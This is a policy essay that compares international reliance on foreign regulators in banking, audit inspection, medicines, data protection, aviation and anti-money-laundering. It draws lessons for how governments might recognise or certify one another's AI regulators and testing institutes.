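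Iceland won the case in January 2013, when the EFTA Court held that the directive did not oblige a state to pay if a crisis of that size overwhelmed its scheme. *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the Case of Icesave Dismissed* (2013), the court's summary of its reasons, explains why the claim of discrimination also failed. Iceland had moved its domestic deposits before the directive's protection took effect, and the Authority had asked only about the minimum payment to foreign savers. The court therefore did not decide whether Iceland had treated foreigners fairly overall.

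Britain had relied on Iceland both to supervise the bank and to insure its customers. The same crisis overwhelmed both protections, though they had looked separate. A country that relies on a foreign AI regulator might make a similar mistake if it counted that regulator's tests and incident warnings as separate safeguards, since a weak or obedient regulator could fail at both.

### Keeping the money at home

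*The Turner Review* concluded that Europe needed either more coordination or more power for host countries. Adair Turner, the British regulator's chairman, said more briefly that banking regulation needed "more Europe or less Europe", a remark Kay quotes in *Do not depend on Otherland to apply the rules*.

In November 2014, the euro countries made the European Central Bank the supervisor of their largest banks, which reduced their need to rely on one another's national authorities. Pooling supervision in this way is easier for countries that already share a currency and a court.

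Elsewhere, host countries took back some control over foreign banks. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014) requires foreign banks with at least $50 billion of US assets outside their branches to place their US subsidiaries under a US holding company. That company must meet US requirements for capital, ready cash and stress tests. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) called this a sharp break with the Federal Reserve's past treatment of foreign banks.

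The Federal Reserve still relied on the home country's capital and stress-test rules for a foreign bank as a whole, but it could restrict the bank's American business if those rules fell short. American branches of foreign banks also faced no separate capital requirement.

Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, defended the policy in *Trust Everyone--But Brand Your Cattle* (Quarles, 2018), whose title is a motto from the ranches of the American West. He explained that many foreign banks in the United States had survived the crisis only with extraordinary support from the American and home governments. A host that already has enough of a bank's money within reach has less reason to seize assets in a panic, so it is freer to cooperate with the home supervisor.

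When Silicon Valley Bank failed in California in March 2023, Britain benefited because the bank's British business had become a subsidiary with its own capital the previous August. Until then it had been a branch. The Bank of England was able to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and its depositors lost nothing.

When a country requires a foreign bank to keep money there, that money can't rescue the bank elsewhere. Suppose a bank has subsidiaries in five countries, and each could lose $10 billion in a crisis, but no more than two are likely to get into trouble at once. The parent could cover them with a central reserve of $20 billion. If every host country demanded full protection, the bank would need $50 billion. International guidelines suggest that a big bank keep in each major subsidiary 75% to 90% of what it would need on its own, or $37.5 billion to $45 billion in total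 in this example. The United States chose about 90%. Quarles suggested reconsidering that figure, partly because other countries might ask less of American banks if the United States lowered it.

Other countries can copy such rules. In 2019 the EU passed a law requiring large foreign banking groups to bring their European subsidiaries under a European parent company, with some exceptions.

A local subsidiary also may not protect depositors if it sends their money abroad. Landsbanki's Guernsey subsidiary passed most of its deposits to other parts of the group, leaving too few assets in Guernsey. Promontory found that Guernsey's regulator had understood this danger and not acted unreasonably, but the subsidiary's depositors still lost more than 8p in every pound, according to Guernsey Press' *Landsbanki depositors receive final payout* (2016).

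According to Reg Report's *Quarles, harkening back to financial crisis, notes need to balance certainty, flexibility* (2019), Quarles said in a 2019 speech that better information from home supervisors might convince host supervisors that they needed less money held in their own countries.

A host country could ask AI companies for something similar, such as a local company with money set aside for damages and staff who can shut the service down. This would help with harm that money can repair and that stops when the service does, but not once somebody had stolen a model's weights or used the model to make a pathogen.

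### When the rules match but the results don't

Countries that struggle to judge one another's supervisors may hope that common rules will make those judgments less important. In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed that banks should hold capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted for risk. Basel III, a tougher set of rules, followed the financial crisis.

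The Committee began reviewing its members' versions of these rules in 2012. In a typical review, a country first assesses itself. A team of experts from other members then compares the country's regulations with the Basel text, visits, and asks banks for data to find out how much each difference matters. The Committee publishes the team's report with one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

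In December 2014, reviewers graded the EU's rules materially non-compliant overall. Of the 14 parts they examined, eight were compliant and four were largely compliant. The rules on banks' own models of credit risk were materially non-compliant, partly because they let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses. The rules on the risk of default by the other party to a derivatives contract were non-compliant because they exempted many contracts with ordinary companies, governments and pension funds from one of the capital charges.

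The EU was too important for the others to exclude, and the reviewers could not fine it. EU laws of 2019 and 2024 adopted more of Basel III but kept the small-business discount and the derivatives exemption. Peer review worked better elsewhere. The Basel Committee reports that many members brought their rules closer to the standard during their reviews, presumably because correcting a rule before the review was published improved the grade. Peer review seems to work well on oversights but poorly on a government's deliberate choices.

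A good grade could also mislead, because the reviewers' job was to compare regulations with the Basel text, not to judge how well officials enforced them. China's rules earned an overall grade of "compliant" in 2013. Six years later, Chinese authorities had to take over Baoshang Bank, whose controlling shareholder had used shell companies to borrow about 156 billion yuan from it. The Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' defences against money laundering, also grades how well the rules work in practice.

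Even honest banks under the same rules can arrive at very different risk weights, which determine how much capital they must hold against each asset. At the 8% minimum, a €100 million loan requires €4 million of capital if its weight is 50%, and €2 million if its weight is 25%. Basel II, the 2004 version of the capital rules, let big banks estimate risks with their own models if their supervisors approved.

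In 2013 the Basel Committee published two studies that tested the results by asking banks to assess the same assets. For one diversified portfolio of trades, 15 banks' models produced capital requirements from about €13 million to €34 million. National supervisors had caused some of that gap by imposing extra multipliers. In the other study, which covered 32 banks' lending, the differences were enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, though most banks were much closer to 10%.

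Banks could report different numbers without cheating, since they had different experience of losses, and defaults by governments and big companies are rare. But a host could not assume that the bank with the higher capital ratio was safer. The Committee decided in 2017 to limit the advantage of using models. Under the new limit, total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the standard method gives €100 billion and a bank's own models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

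Supervisors also work differently from country to country. *The Turner Review* reported that the main American bank regulator kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank of Citibank's size, while Britain planned 10 to 20 for a major bank and kept none on site permanently. Yet the American approach had been no better at preventing failures, and Canada had come through the crisis fairly well with fewer supervisors per bank than the United States. So a foreign government can't judge the quality of another country's supervision from its rules or its number of inspectors.

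AI testing leaves even more to judgement than calculating bank capital does. Two institutes could follow the same instructions for testing whether a model helps with hacking, and one might work much harder to draw out the dangerous ability. If both tested the same model, as the banks assessed the same assets, the difference would show.

### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audits

After accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, a 2002 American law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The law covered foreign auditors too. Many governments let the inspectors in or arranged joint inspections, but China refused, citing its sovereignty and the risk of audit papers containing state secrets. A revised Chinese securities law, in force from March 2020, barred foreign regulators from gathering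 evidence directly in China and barred companies from handing over documents without official approval.

American inspectors wanted to see auditors' working papers, which record what the auditors checked and what evidence they found. Without these papers, American regulators could not examine the audits that American investors in more than 200 Chinese companies relied on. Chinese regulators could inspect the auditors, but the United States did not accept their inspections as a substitute for its own.

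For years, the United States tolerated this because Chinese listings were good business for its exchanges. In April 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about 2.2 billion yuan of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act with support from both parties. The act required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

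The PCAOB formally found in December 2021 that China was obstructing inspections, and American regulators began naming the companies affected. On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed a Statement of Protocol, which allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the people who had done the audits. China won some control over the procedure. The documents would pass through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews, and inspectors could view some sensitive data but not take it away.

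More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn testing whether China would keep the deal. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB declared that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its finding of obstruction, which stopped the countdown to delisting.

In reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. In each of these seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That is 88% of the audits, compared with about 40% in all the PCAOB's inspections in 2022. Eight audits are too few for a precise comparison, and the PCAOB, which often picks risky audits, said that such results were not unexpected in a first inspection. A deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts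 were false. But foreigners had been relying on these audits for years with no way to discover how weak the evidence behind them was.

The PCAOB also used its new access to punish misconduct. In November 2023 it fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, mostly because staff at PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms had cheated on training tests.

The agreement has since faced a threat from Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to its overseer, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, warned that this could endanger the agreement with China. The Senate dropped the idea, but the Commission's chairman pushed Williams out in July, and a new chairman and several new members took over in early 2026. By then the PCAOB had not renewed its finding of obstruction, and the law on delisting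 was still in force. China could now wonder whether the PCAOB would last, as foreign governments do about CAISI.

### Could market access open AI laboratories?

The audit dispute is encouraging because the two governments did not need to trust each other. The United States made a specific demand, could tell whether China had met it, and attached a penalty that would take effect almost automatically. Chinese companies could not easily replace American investors. China's government had refused for most of two decades, but it gave way 20 months after the law passed.

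But some of the most sensitive companies left before the inspectors came. Two weeks before the agreement, five big state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China could then open the remaining files at less risk to its secrets. AI developers could make the same choice by withdrawing their strongest models from a foreign market while still using them at home. The threat of exclusion works best on a company that needs foreign customers more than secrecy, but the most dangerous models may be the ones whose developers, or governments, value secrecy most.

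The EU has the best chance of using its market this way against American developers, which earn money there and already face its legal powers of inspection. But blocking a leading model would deprive European companies of it, and the American government could retaliate, as it has threatened to do over European rules for technology companies. When the United States threatened to delist Chinese companies, the Chinese government wanted them to stay listed. The American government, by contrast, might side with an American developer against the EU.

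Market access offers less leverage over AI between the United States and China than it did over audits. Anthropic already turns away Chinese business, so China can't threaten the company with losing it. American officials could keep Chinese AI services out of the United States or forbid companies to use Chinese models, but they could not recall open weights that people had already downloaded, and the developers of free models might lose little income. Access to advanced chips would be a stronger inducement for Chinese developers, but the United States already restricts it for security reasons. To use chips as leverage, the United States would have to offer to relax those restrictions in return for inspections, and China would have to believe the offer would last.

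Timing is also a problem, because a model may be obsolete by the time two governments agree on how to test it, while an auditor's papers are still worth reading a year later. A government that wants to use access to its market to get inspectors into AI laboratories would need to have the law in place before it is worried about a particular model.

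## Can a finding that foreign rules are equivalent replace trust?

The United States sent its own inspectors to Hong Kong because it would not accept Chinese inspections of Chinese auditors. In other fields, governments accept foreign checks in place of their own after a formal assessment. An equivalence finding is one country's decision that another's rules and supervision achieve the same result as its own. A mutual recognition agreement commits two countries to accept each other's inspections, tests or certificates. Neither requires identical rules. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (Verdier, 2011) notes that people often see mutual recognition as a substitute for harmonisation, which means making countries' rules alike.

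### How recognition works

The details differ from field to field, but most arrangements go through the same steps:

1. Officials compare the two sets of rules, looking for the same protection, not the same wording.
2. They assess the foreign authority, including its legal powers, its staff and how it enforces the rules.
3. They grant recognition in full or in part. They might cover only some products, or keep the right to make extra checks.
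4. They monitor the authority through shared reports, joint visits and notice of any change in its rules.
5. They suspend or withdraw recognition if the authority no longer meets the conditions.

*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes "managed" recognition, in which strength at one step can make up for weakness at another. A country with doubts about a partner's rules can begin by recognizing them for a few products, then add more as the two regulators get used to working together.

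They also distinguish trust from confidence. Trust is personal and involves more risk, while confidence rests on knowing how a foreign institution works and will probably continue to work. Management lets a country depend more on confidence and less on trust, but it can't eliminate the need for trust, because a regulator never sees everything its partner does.

A country can recognise another country's standards, or only its checks. If the United States recognised European standards for radios, a radio that met them could be sold in America. If it recognised only European checks, a European laboratory would test the radio against American standards. A country keeps more control under the second arrangement, but laboratories must learn both countries' standards and manufacturers may have to make two versions of a product. After several years of agreements of this second kind, the European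 Commission concluded in 2004 that they had not worked and that it was better to start from equivalent or shared standards.

### Clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. If one side can't pay, the clearing house does, so banks in many countries could be hurt at once if it failed.

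The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American derivatives, lets European clearing houses follow some European rules instead of the corresponding American ones, an arrangement called substituted compliance. The Federal Register's *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2016) explains that the CFTC compares individual requirements rather than the foreign system as a whole. It considers each rule's scope and aims, how thoroughly the foreign regulator supervises, and whether that regulator can enforce the rule. The CFTC accepted EU rules on financial resources, risk management, settlement and defaults that year.

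A European clearing house must still register with the CFTC, and American law still governs how it protects American customers' money. The CFTC also makes agreements with home regulators on sharing information and visiting clearing houses. It relied most on foreign regulators where American customers had the least at stake. It gave some clearing houses in Australia, Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong a fuller exemption, on condition that they did not serve American customers generally.

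The CFTC mainly compared the laws as written. It said it assumed that the EU's rules were in full force and that no national authority was acting contrary to them. Its agreements with those authorities gave it ways to find out later if either assumption was wrong.

The EU had to make its own finding about American rules before it could recognize American clearing houses. The two sides took more than three years to reach a settlement, according to the CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016). Both systems followed the same international principles, and each was stricter than the other in some respects.

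One difference concerned margin, the deposit that a clearing house collects in case a trader defaults. American rules for futures required enough to cover at least one day of losses, while the EU wanted enough for two. If each day's price change is independent of the last, a typical two-day loss is about √2 times a typical one-day loss, so the European rule could require about 41% more money.

The two sides compromised. American clearing houses seeking recognition had to use the two-day standard for their members' own trades in exchange-traded derivatives. They also had to hold enough resources to survive the default of the two members whose failure would cost them most, and take steps to keep margin demands from rising sharply in a crisis. The EU exempted American farm contracts traded and cleared within the United States, and considered letting its own clearing houses use a standard closer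 to the American one for clients' trades.

This worked because the regulators could express most of their disagreement in numbers. Neither government seriously suspected the other of wanting its own clearing houses to fail.

### Switzerland meets the standard and loses recognition

In December 2017 the European Commission had to decide whether EU investment firms could keep trading shares on Swiss stock exchanges. EU law set four conditions, covering supervision and enforcement, rules for admitting shares to trading, disclosure by companies, and the prevention of market abuse. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) found that Switzerland met all four.

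The Commission nevertheless limited the decision to one year. It said any extension should depend in particular on progress towards a wider agreement on how Switzerland takes part in the EU's single market. American, Hong Kong and Australian exchanges received recognition without a time limit, and Mondaq notes that the Swiss limit was not based on any fault in Swiss law or supervision.

A year later the European Commission again found that Switzerland met the conditions, but *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) extended recognition by only six months, again citing the wider agreement. The Swiss government then asked for clarifications on state subsidies, wage protection and EU citizens' right to free movement, according to Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland’s lost equivalence status* (2019). None of these issues concerned the supervision of a stock exchange. The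 Commission let recognition lapse on 30 June 2019.

The Commission publicly argued in 2017 that trading in Switzerland affected EU markets more than trading in the other countries did, and that closer commercial ties required a special framework (for example, every share in the Swiss top 20 index also traded in the EU; European Commission, 2017). A greater effect on EU markets could justify watching Swiss supervisors more closely, but not withdrawing recognition when nobody had found anything wrong with them. The Commission seems to have been franker in private. Agence Europe's *Link between institutional agreement and equivalence for Swiss stock exchange* reports that the Commission explained to member states' ambassadors why it was using a technical decision to exert political pressure. The ambassadors generally supported the link, with some reservations.

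The pressure did not work very well. Switzerland banned EU exchanges from trading the shares of Swiss companies listed in Switzerland. Since those shares no longer traded in the EU, the EU's rule no longer stopped its firms from buying them in Switzerland. Bruegel found little effect on Swiss trading in the first few weeks. The ban became part of ordinary Swiss law in 2024, according to *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025), a summary by SIF, the Swiss government's international finance office. The EU has since changed its rule, and *Stock Market Equivalence EU / UK*, part of the handbook of the Swiss exchange SIX, describes the ban as no longer necessary for the EU.

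Switzerland could resist because most trading in its big companies' shares already took place at home. A country that depended more on the other side's market would have had to give in or accept the harm. Passing an assessment did not protect the Swiss exchanges, just as good testing did not protect the UK's AI Security Institute when Washington held back American models in 2026.

### Medicines, at the second attempt

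American and European inspectors visit drug factories to check whether the equipment, materials and procedures will reliably produce the medicine as intended, which regulators call good manufacturing practice. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to rely on each other's inspections. *Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a 1999 report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a three-year transition during which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was to assess the systems of all 15 countries then in the EU.

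The two sides never fully put this part of the agreement into practice. According to PharmTech, they disagreed about protecting companies' confidential information, and the FDA was not convinced that every European authority was competent. Ten countries joined the EU in 2004, giving the FDA ten more systems to worry about.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer add a bureaucratic reason. American trade officials wanted the deal more than the FDA did, but the FDA had to carry it out and would take the blame if a bad medicine got through. The FDA resisted where it thought the agreement might compromise its mission. Governments negotiating over AI could easily repeat this mistake by letting diplomats promise to rely on foreign regulators when their own testers won't do so.

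The FDA also had good reason to want help. Imports of the products it regulated had grown from 500,000 shipments in 1970 to 3.7 million in 1996, and every inspector sent to a well-run factory in Europe was unavailable to inspect a riskier one elsewhere. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) recounts that from 2014 the agency sent staff to watch EU officials audit each national inspectorate. The agency also arranged confidentiality commitments with each inspectorate.

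The new agreement, set out in the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017), has seven criteria for recognising an authority. The authority must have:

- legal power to inspect against a manufacturing standard
- ethical management of conflicts of interest
- the ability to evaluate and reduce risks
- appropriate oversight of the factories in its territory
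- sufficient resources, which it actually uses
- trained inspectors who can spot practices that might harm patients
- the tools to protect the public from bad medicines

Each European authority had to give the FDA an audit report, four inspection reports, the inspectors' training records, a list of its factories and a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest. Once the FDA had these in English, it had 70 days to decide whether to recognize the authority. If it refused, it had to explain what the authority should fix.

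The FDA needed to approve only eight authorities before the agreement could start, and it had assessed that many by 1 November 2017. But the whole agreement would end on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had received all the paperwork on time and still not finished its assessments. The FDA recognised Germany on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia, the last of the then 28 EU countries, on 11 July. The EU had assessed the FDA in 2017.

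The agreement also requires less trust than its name suggests. Each side accepts the facts in the other's inspection reports, but it can reject a report that looks inconsistent or inadequate, ask for a new inspection or, in exceptional cases, send its own inspectors. It can suspend an authority if it gives written reasons. The FDA can observe an audit of each European authority every five or six years. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine.

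Abdoo writes that by December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European inspectors had made 29 visits at the FDA's request, and the FDA had made 14 for the Europeans. Once the FDA had recognised all the national authorities, importers in the EU could also stop retesting each batch of American medicine, as long as the manufacturer had done the tests in the United States.

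These figures measure how much work was saved and don't show whether medicines became safer. The National Academies found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work anywhere. Still, the EU and the US have been satisfied enough to extend theirs. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) reports that EU authorities may now also rely on FDA inspections in third countries, and that the FDA finished assessing the EU's authorities for veterinary medicines in May 2026. The agreement still excludes human vaccines.

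None of the seven criteria directly addresses whether a government could order its inspectors to hide problems at a factory. The FDA's questionnaire covered conflicts of interest, and neither side had much reason to suspect anything worse. Findings of equivalence have faced a harder test with personal data.

### Personal data and the independence of American overseers

Companies can freely send personal data from the EU to another country if the European Commission finds that the country protects the data adequately. In 2000 the Commission made such a finding for American companies that joined a scheme called Safe Harbor. These companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission could punish those that broke the promise.

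To see how this would work, European officials met BBB OnLine, a private American body that certified websites' privacy practices, and they grew more comfortable with private oversight backed by the Federal Trade Commission. But they mostly studied how well Americans could control companies. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents showing how much data the American government was collecting from those companies.

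Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European Commission's finding that the data was adequately protected there. The court held that protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU, and objected that American authorities had general access to the data while Europeans had no legal remedy.

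A replacement called Privacy Shield followed in 2016. It gave Europeans an ombudsperson in the US State Department who would look into complaints about surveillance. The Commission reviewed it in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found its protection adequate each time. The Court struck it down too in 2020. The Court found that American surveillance was still not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was part of the executive branch and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarises the grounds in both cases as privacy and redress.

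The Commission had more information than Schrems, yet twice it defended a finding that he persuaded judges to annul. It also had more to lose, since thousands of companies relied on the transfers and ending them would have caused a quarrel with Washington. In the Swiss case, the Commission withdrew recognition although it had found nothing wrong. In both cases, its relations with the other country probably influenced the decision at least as much as the quality of that country's supervision did.

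The third attempt, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023. It relied on an order by President Biden that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate. The order also led to a Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and can make binding decisions on complaints. Despite its name, the court is part of the executive branch. In the order, Biden also asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency that examines counterterrorism programmes, to review the new safeguards and check each year how the complaints process was working.

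In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, too few for the board to conduct most of its formal business. Two of the three sued. A federal judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. In March, Trump also removed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which still enforces companies' promises.

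Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had already asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) reports that he sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity. The General Court ruled against him on 3 September 2025. It found that the American review court had enough guarantees of independence, partly because only the attorney general could dismiss its judges, and only for cause. It also held that the agencies did not need prior approval to collect data in bulk, since the review court could examine the collection afterwards.

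But the General Court judged the Commission's finding on the facts of July 2023, when the oversight board still had its members, so the later removals did not count. The judgment left the Commission to monitor later developments, as BCLP's *The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework survives an annulment challenge* also observes. The Commission can suspend or repeal its finding, though its record on Privacy Shield is not encouraging.

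Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. He is asking the Court of Justice to set aside the judgment and annul the framework, according to the notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The EU's Official Journal published his four grounds on 22 December, MLex's *Pleas in French lawmaker's appeal against EU-US data transfer deal published* (2025) reports. Such appeals often take well over a year, and the framework stays in force unless the Court annuls it.

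Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. A president could revoke the executive order behind it without Congress's approval. An assessment of a foreign body's independence can therefore be accurate when it is made and out of date after the next election. The finding would last longer if a statute protected that independence, although the statute that created the oversight board did not keep its members in office.

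Data can also keep flowing to a country after it loses recognition. After 2020 many companies kept sending data to the United States under standard contracts, which the Court had allowed on conditions. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for relying on such contracts without enough protection. Companies also can't easily bring back data they have already sent.

### What AI lacks

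A government that wanted to recognise a foreign AI regulator would have much less to assess than the FDA did.

| | Drug factories | Clearing houses | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled standard? | Yes, good manufacturing practice | Yes, international principles from 2012 | No, and only some countries have binding rules |
| Record of enforcement? | Decades of inspections | In some cases, years of joint supervision | Very little |
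| Agreed result? | The factory reliably makes the product as intended | The clearing house survives its members' defaults | None |

Substituted compliance lets a company follow one country's rule in place of another's, so both countries need a rule. The EU could not sensibly find that voluntary American or British testing had the same effect as a legal duty, because a company could decline the test. The EU could instead ask American testers to check models against European rules, but CAISI, the US testing body, would be an odd choice because its mandate includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation.

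The EU's AI Office has only just begun to use its enforcement powers, so nobody can yet know how it would treat a popular European model that failed a test, or whether it would back down if the US threatened tariffs. The FDA observed audits of European inspectorates for years before it relied on all of them. Over a similar period, an AI institute's methods, staff and political instructions might change several times.

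Governments don't agree on how much help with hacking a model may give before it is too dangerous to release, or on how to weigh that danger against the model's benefits. They don't fully agree on medicines either, so each still decides for itself which ones to approve. The inspection agreement succeeded partly because it left out those approval decisions. A similar agreement on AI would cover narrower questions of fact, such as whether a developer ran the tests it reported or keeps its model weights as secure as it claims. A foreign government could accept those findings and still decide for itself whether the model was safe enough.

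Independence from government would be the hardest thing to assess. An observer can judge an inspector's skill within a few days, but may not learn whether her government would let her report something embarrassing until she has something embarrassing to report. Europeans have spent more than two decades on this question with an ally whose laws and court cases they can read. A similar finding between the United States and China would rest on far less evidence.

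Withdrawing recognition would also be less useful than it is for medicines. A country that stops trusting a foreign drug inspector can stop the next shipment. Nicolaidis and Shaffer warned in 2005 that technology could make recognition hard to reverse, citing satellite television, which Britain had no practical way to stop people from watching. Open-weight models are even harder to keep out, so a regulator would have to detect its partner's decline before the next release.

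As a precaution, a government could make recognition expire unless the partner passes a new assessment, or suspend it automatically if an oversight board loses its quorum. Expiry dates force the government to reassess its partner, but they also give it regular chances to make unrelated demands, as the EU did with Switzerland. An AI agreement could limit that danger by adopting the medicines agreement's rule that a country suspending a foreign authority must give objective reasons in writing and, if asked, discuss how to fix the problem.

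## Could an international body certify national AI regulators?

If ten governments each assessed the other nine's AI regulators, they would have to make 90 assessments. A shared body would need to make only ten, and it would be harder for any one government to tie the verdicts to a trade dispute, as the EU did with Switzerland. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a body, the International AI Organization. It would certify countries, rather than companies, whose oversight met a minimum standard, and members would restrict trade in AI with countries that failed.

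### Standards, audits and trade

The proposal sketches a standard under which each country would license three things:

- **Models** trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations. The developer would tell its regulator in advance about the training method, data and chips, and would have the model's risks evaluated.
- **Companies** that train such models. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had obeyed earlier rules.
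- **Data centres** with more than, say, 1,000 specialised chips. They would have to account for the chips they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report when a customer trained a frontier model.

The two numbers are consistent, since a leading chip of 2023 could do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 1,000 of them would take about a month to reach 10^24. The authors expected the threshold to need adjusting as algorithms improved.

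Auditors would check whether a country had put the standard into law, whether it could reliably enforce it, and probably whether its oversight got results. They would deal with the regulator and mostly stay out of companies' laboratories. This is meant to reassure governments that worry about exposing their developers' secrets, but the auditors would then see mainly what the regulator chose to show them. A country too small to build its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

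Members would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips or models. To keep its own certificate, a member would have to write these restrictions into its laws. Punishing a violation usually takes political will, and each government would rather leave the job to someone else. Under this scheme the penalty would already be in force, and governments would have to agree among themselves to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that the departure of one big market could lead others to drop the restrictions too.

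Import bans would be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A customs officer can inspect a plane, but code written with an uncertified model may show no sign of where it came from. The proposal also excludes AI built for a state's military or intelligence services, so a government could escape the audits by moving a dangerous project into a defence laboratory. And it can start only after countries agree on minimum standards, which they have not yet done.

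No government has set up the organisation. Its proposers wanted a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the structure within six months. After the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments instead founded testing institutes and the International Network, which joins ten of them but does not certify anyone. Researchers still cite the proposal, for example in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. Trager and Harack have since worked on technical ways to verify what developers do, which would reduce the need to rely on regulators.

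### How aviation authorities rate one another

GovAI's short version of the proposal, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, names civil aviation as one of its models. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum safety standards. Since 1999 it has audited how well each member oversees its aviation. Auditors ask a long list of questions about laws, staff, licensing and how officials deal with safety problems, and ICAO publishes the scores. If a country can't properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic control, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern".

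ICAO can't ban anyone from flying, but its standards have force because governments with big aviation markets use them to decide which foreign airlines to let in. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own assessments of foreign authorities since 1992. It puts a country in Category 1 if its authority meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't add routes to the United States, and the FAA can ban them altogether. China and the EU have related policies.

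In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation oversight, including in how officials had licensed airlines. Japan, South Korea and China blocked new flights by Thai carriers within weeks, and the FAA lowered Thailand's rating that December. Thailand created a new aviation authority and rechecked its airlines from scratch. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA, which applied ICAO's standards and made its own judgment, didn't restore the top rating until April 2025.

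The FAA has also downgraded friendly countries, including Israel in 2008 and Mexico in 2021, which is some evidence that the ratings aren't based only on diplomacy. Mexico got its rating back in 2023 after changing its laws. These cases show that a threat to market access can make governments hire inspectors and rewrite rules. It is harder to tell whether the threat prevents crashes, because crashes are rare and flying has become safer almost everywhere.

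Politics affects which regulators get audited. ICAO audits its members' aviation authorities but not Taiwan's, because it follows the UN in not recognising Taiwan. A UN certifier for AI would have the same problem with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Power matters too. The FAA rates the regulators of all countries whose airlines fly to America, but no foreign authority has had comparable leverage over the FAA.

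### Listing countries for dirty money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Officials from other countries compare each country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations, much as the Basel reviewers do with banking rules. They also judge how well the country's system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers and confiscating their profits.

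A country with serious weaknesses can go on a "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan of reforms. The worst cases go on a "black list", and FATF members are supposed to take extra precautions or countermeasures against them. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks become warier of listed countries. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP in emerging and developing countries. Listed countries often have other troubles at the same time, so the figure may overstate the effect of listing.

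Many countries seem to adopt the FATF's recommendations mainly to satisfy reviewers, and passing a law is the quickest way to do that. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still got poor results in practice. Some governments have also used the standards as an excuse to restrict charities and critics, and in 2021 the FATF began a study of such side effects. An AI standard could do similar damage if a government cited "safety" to license only developers it could control.

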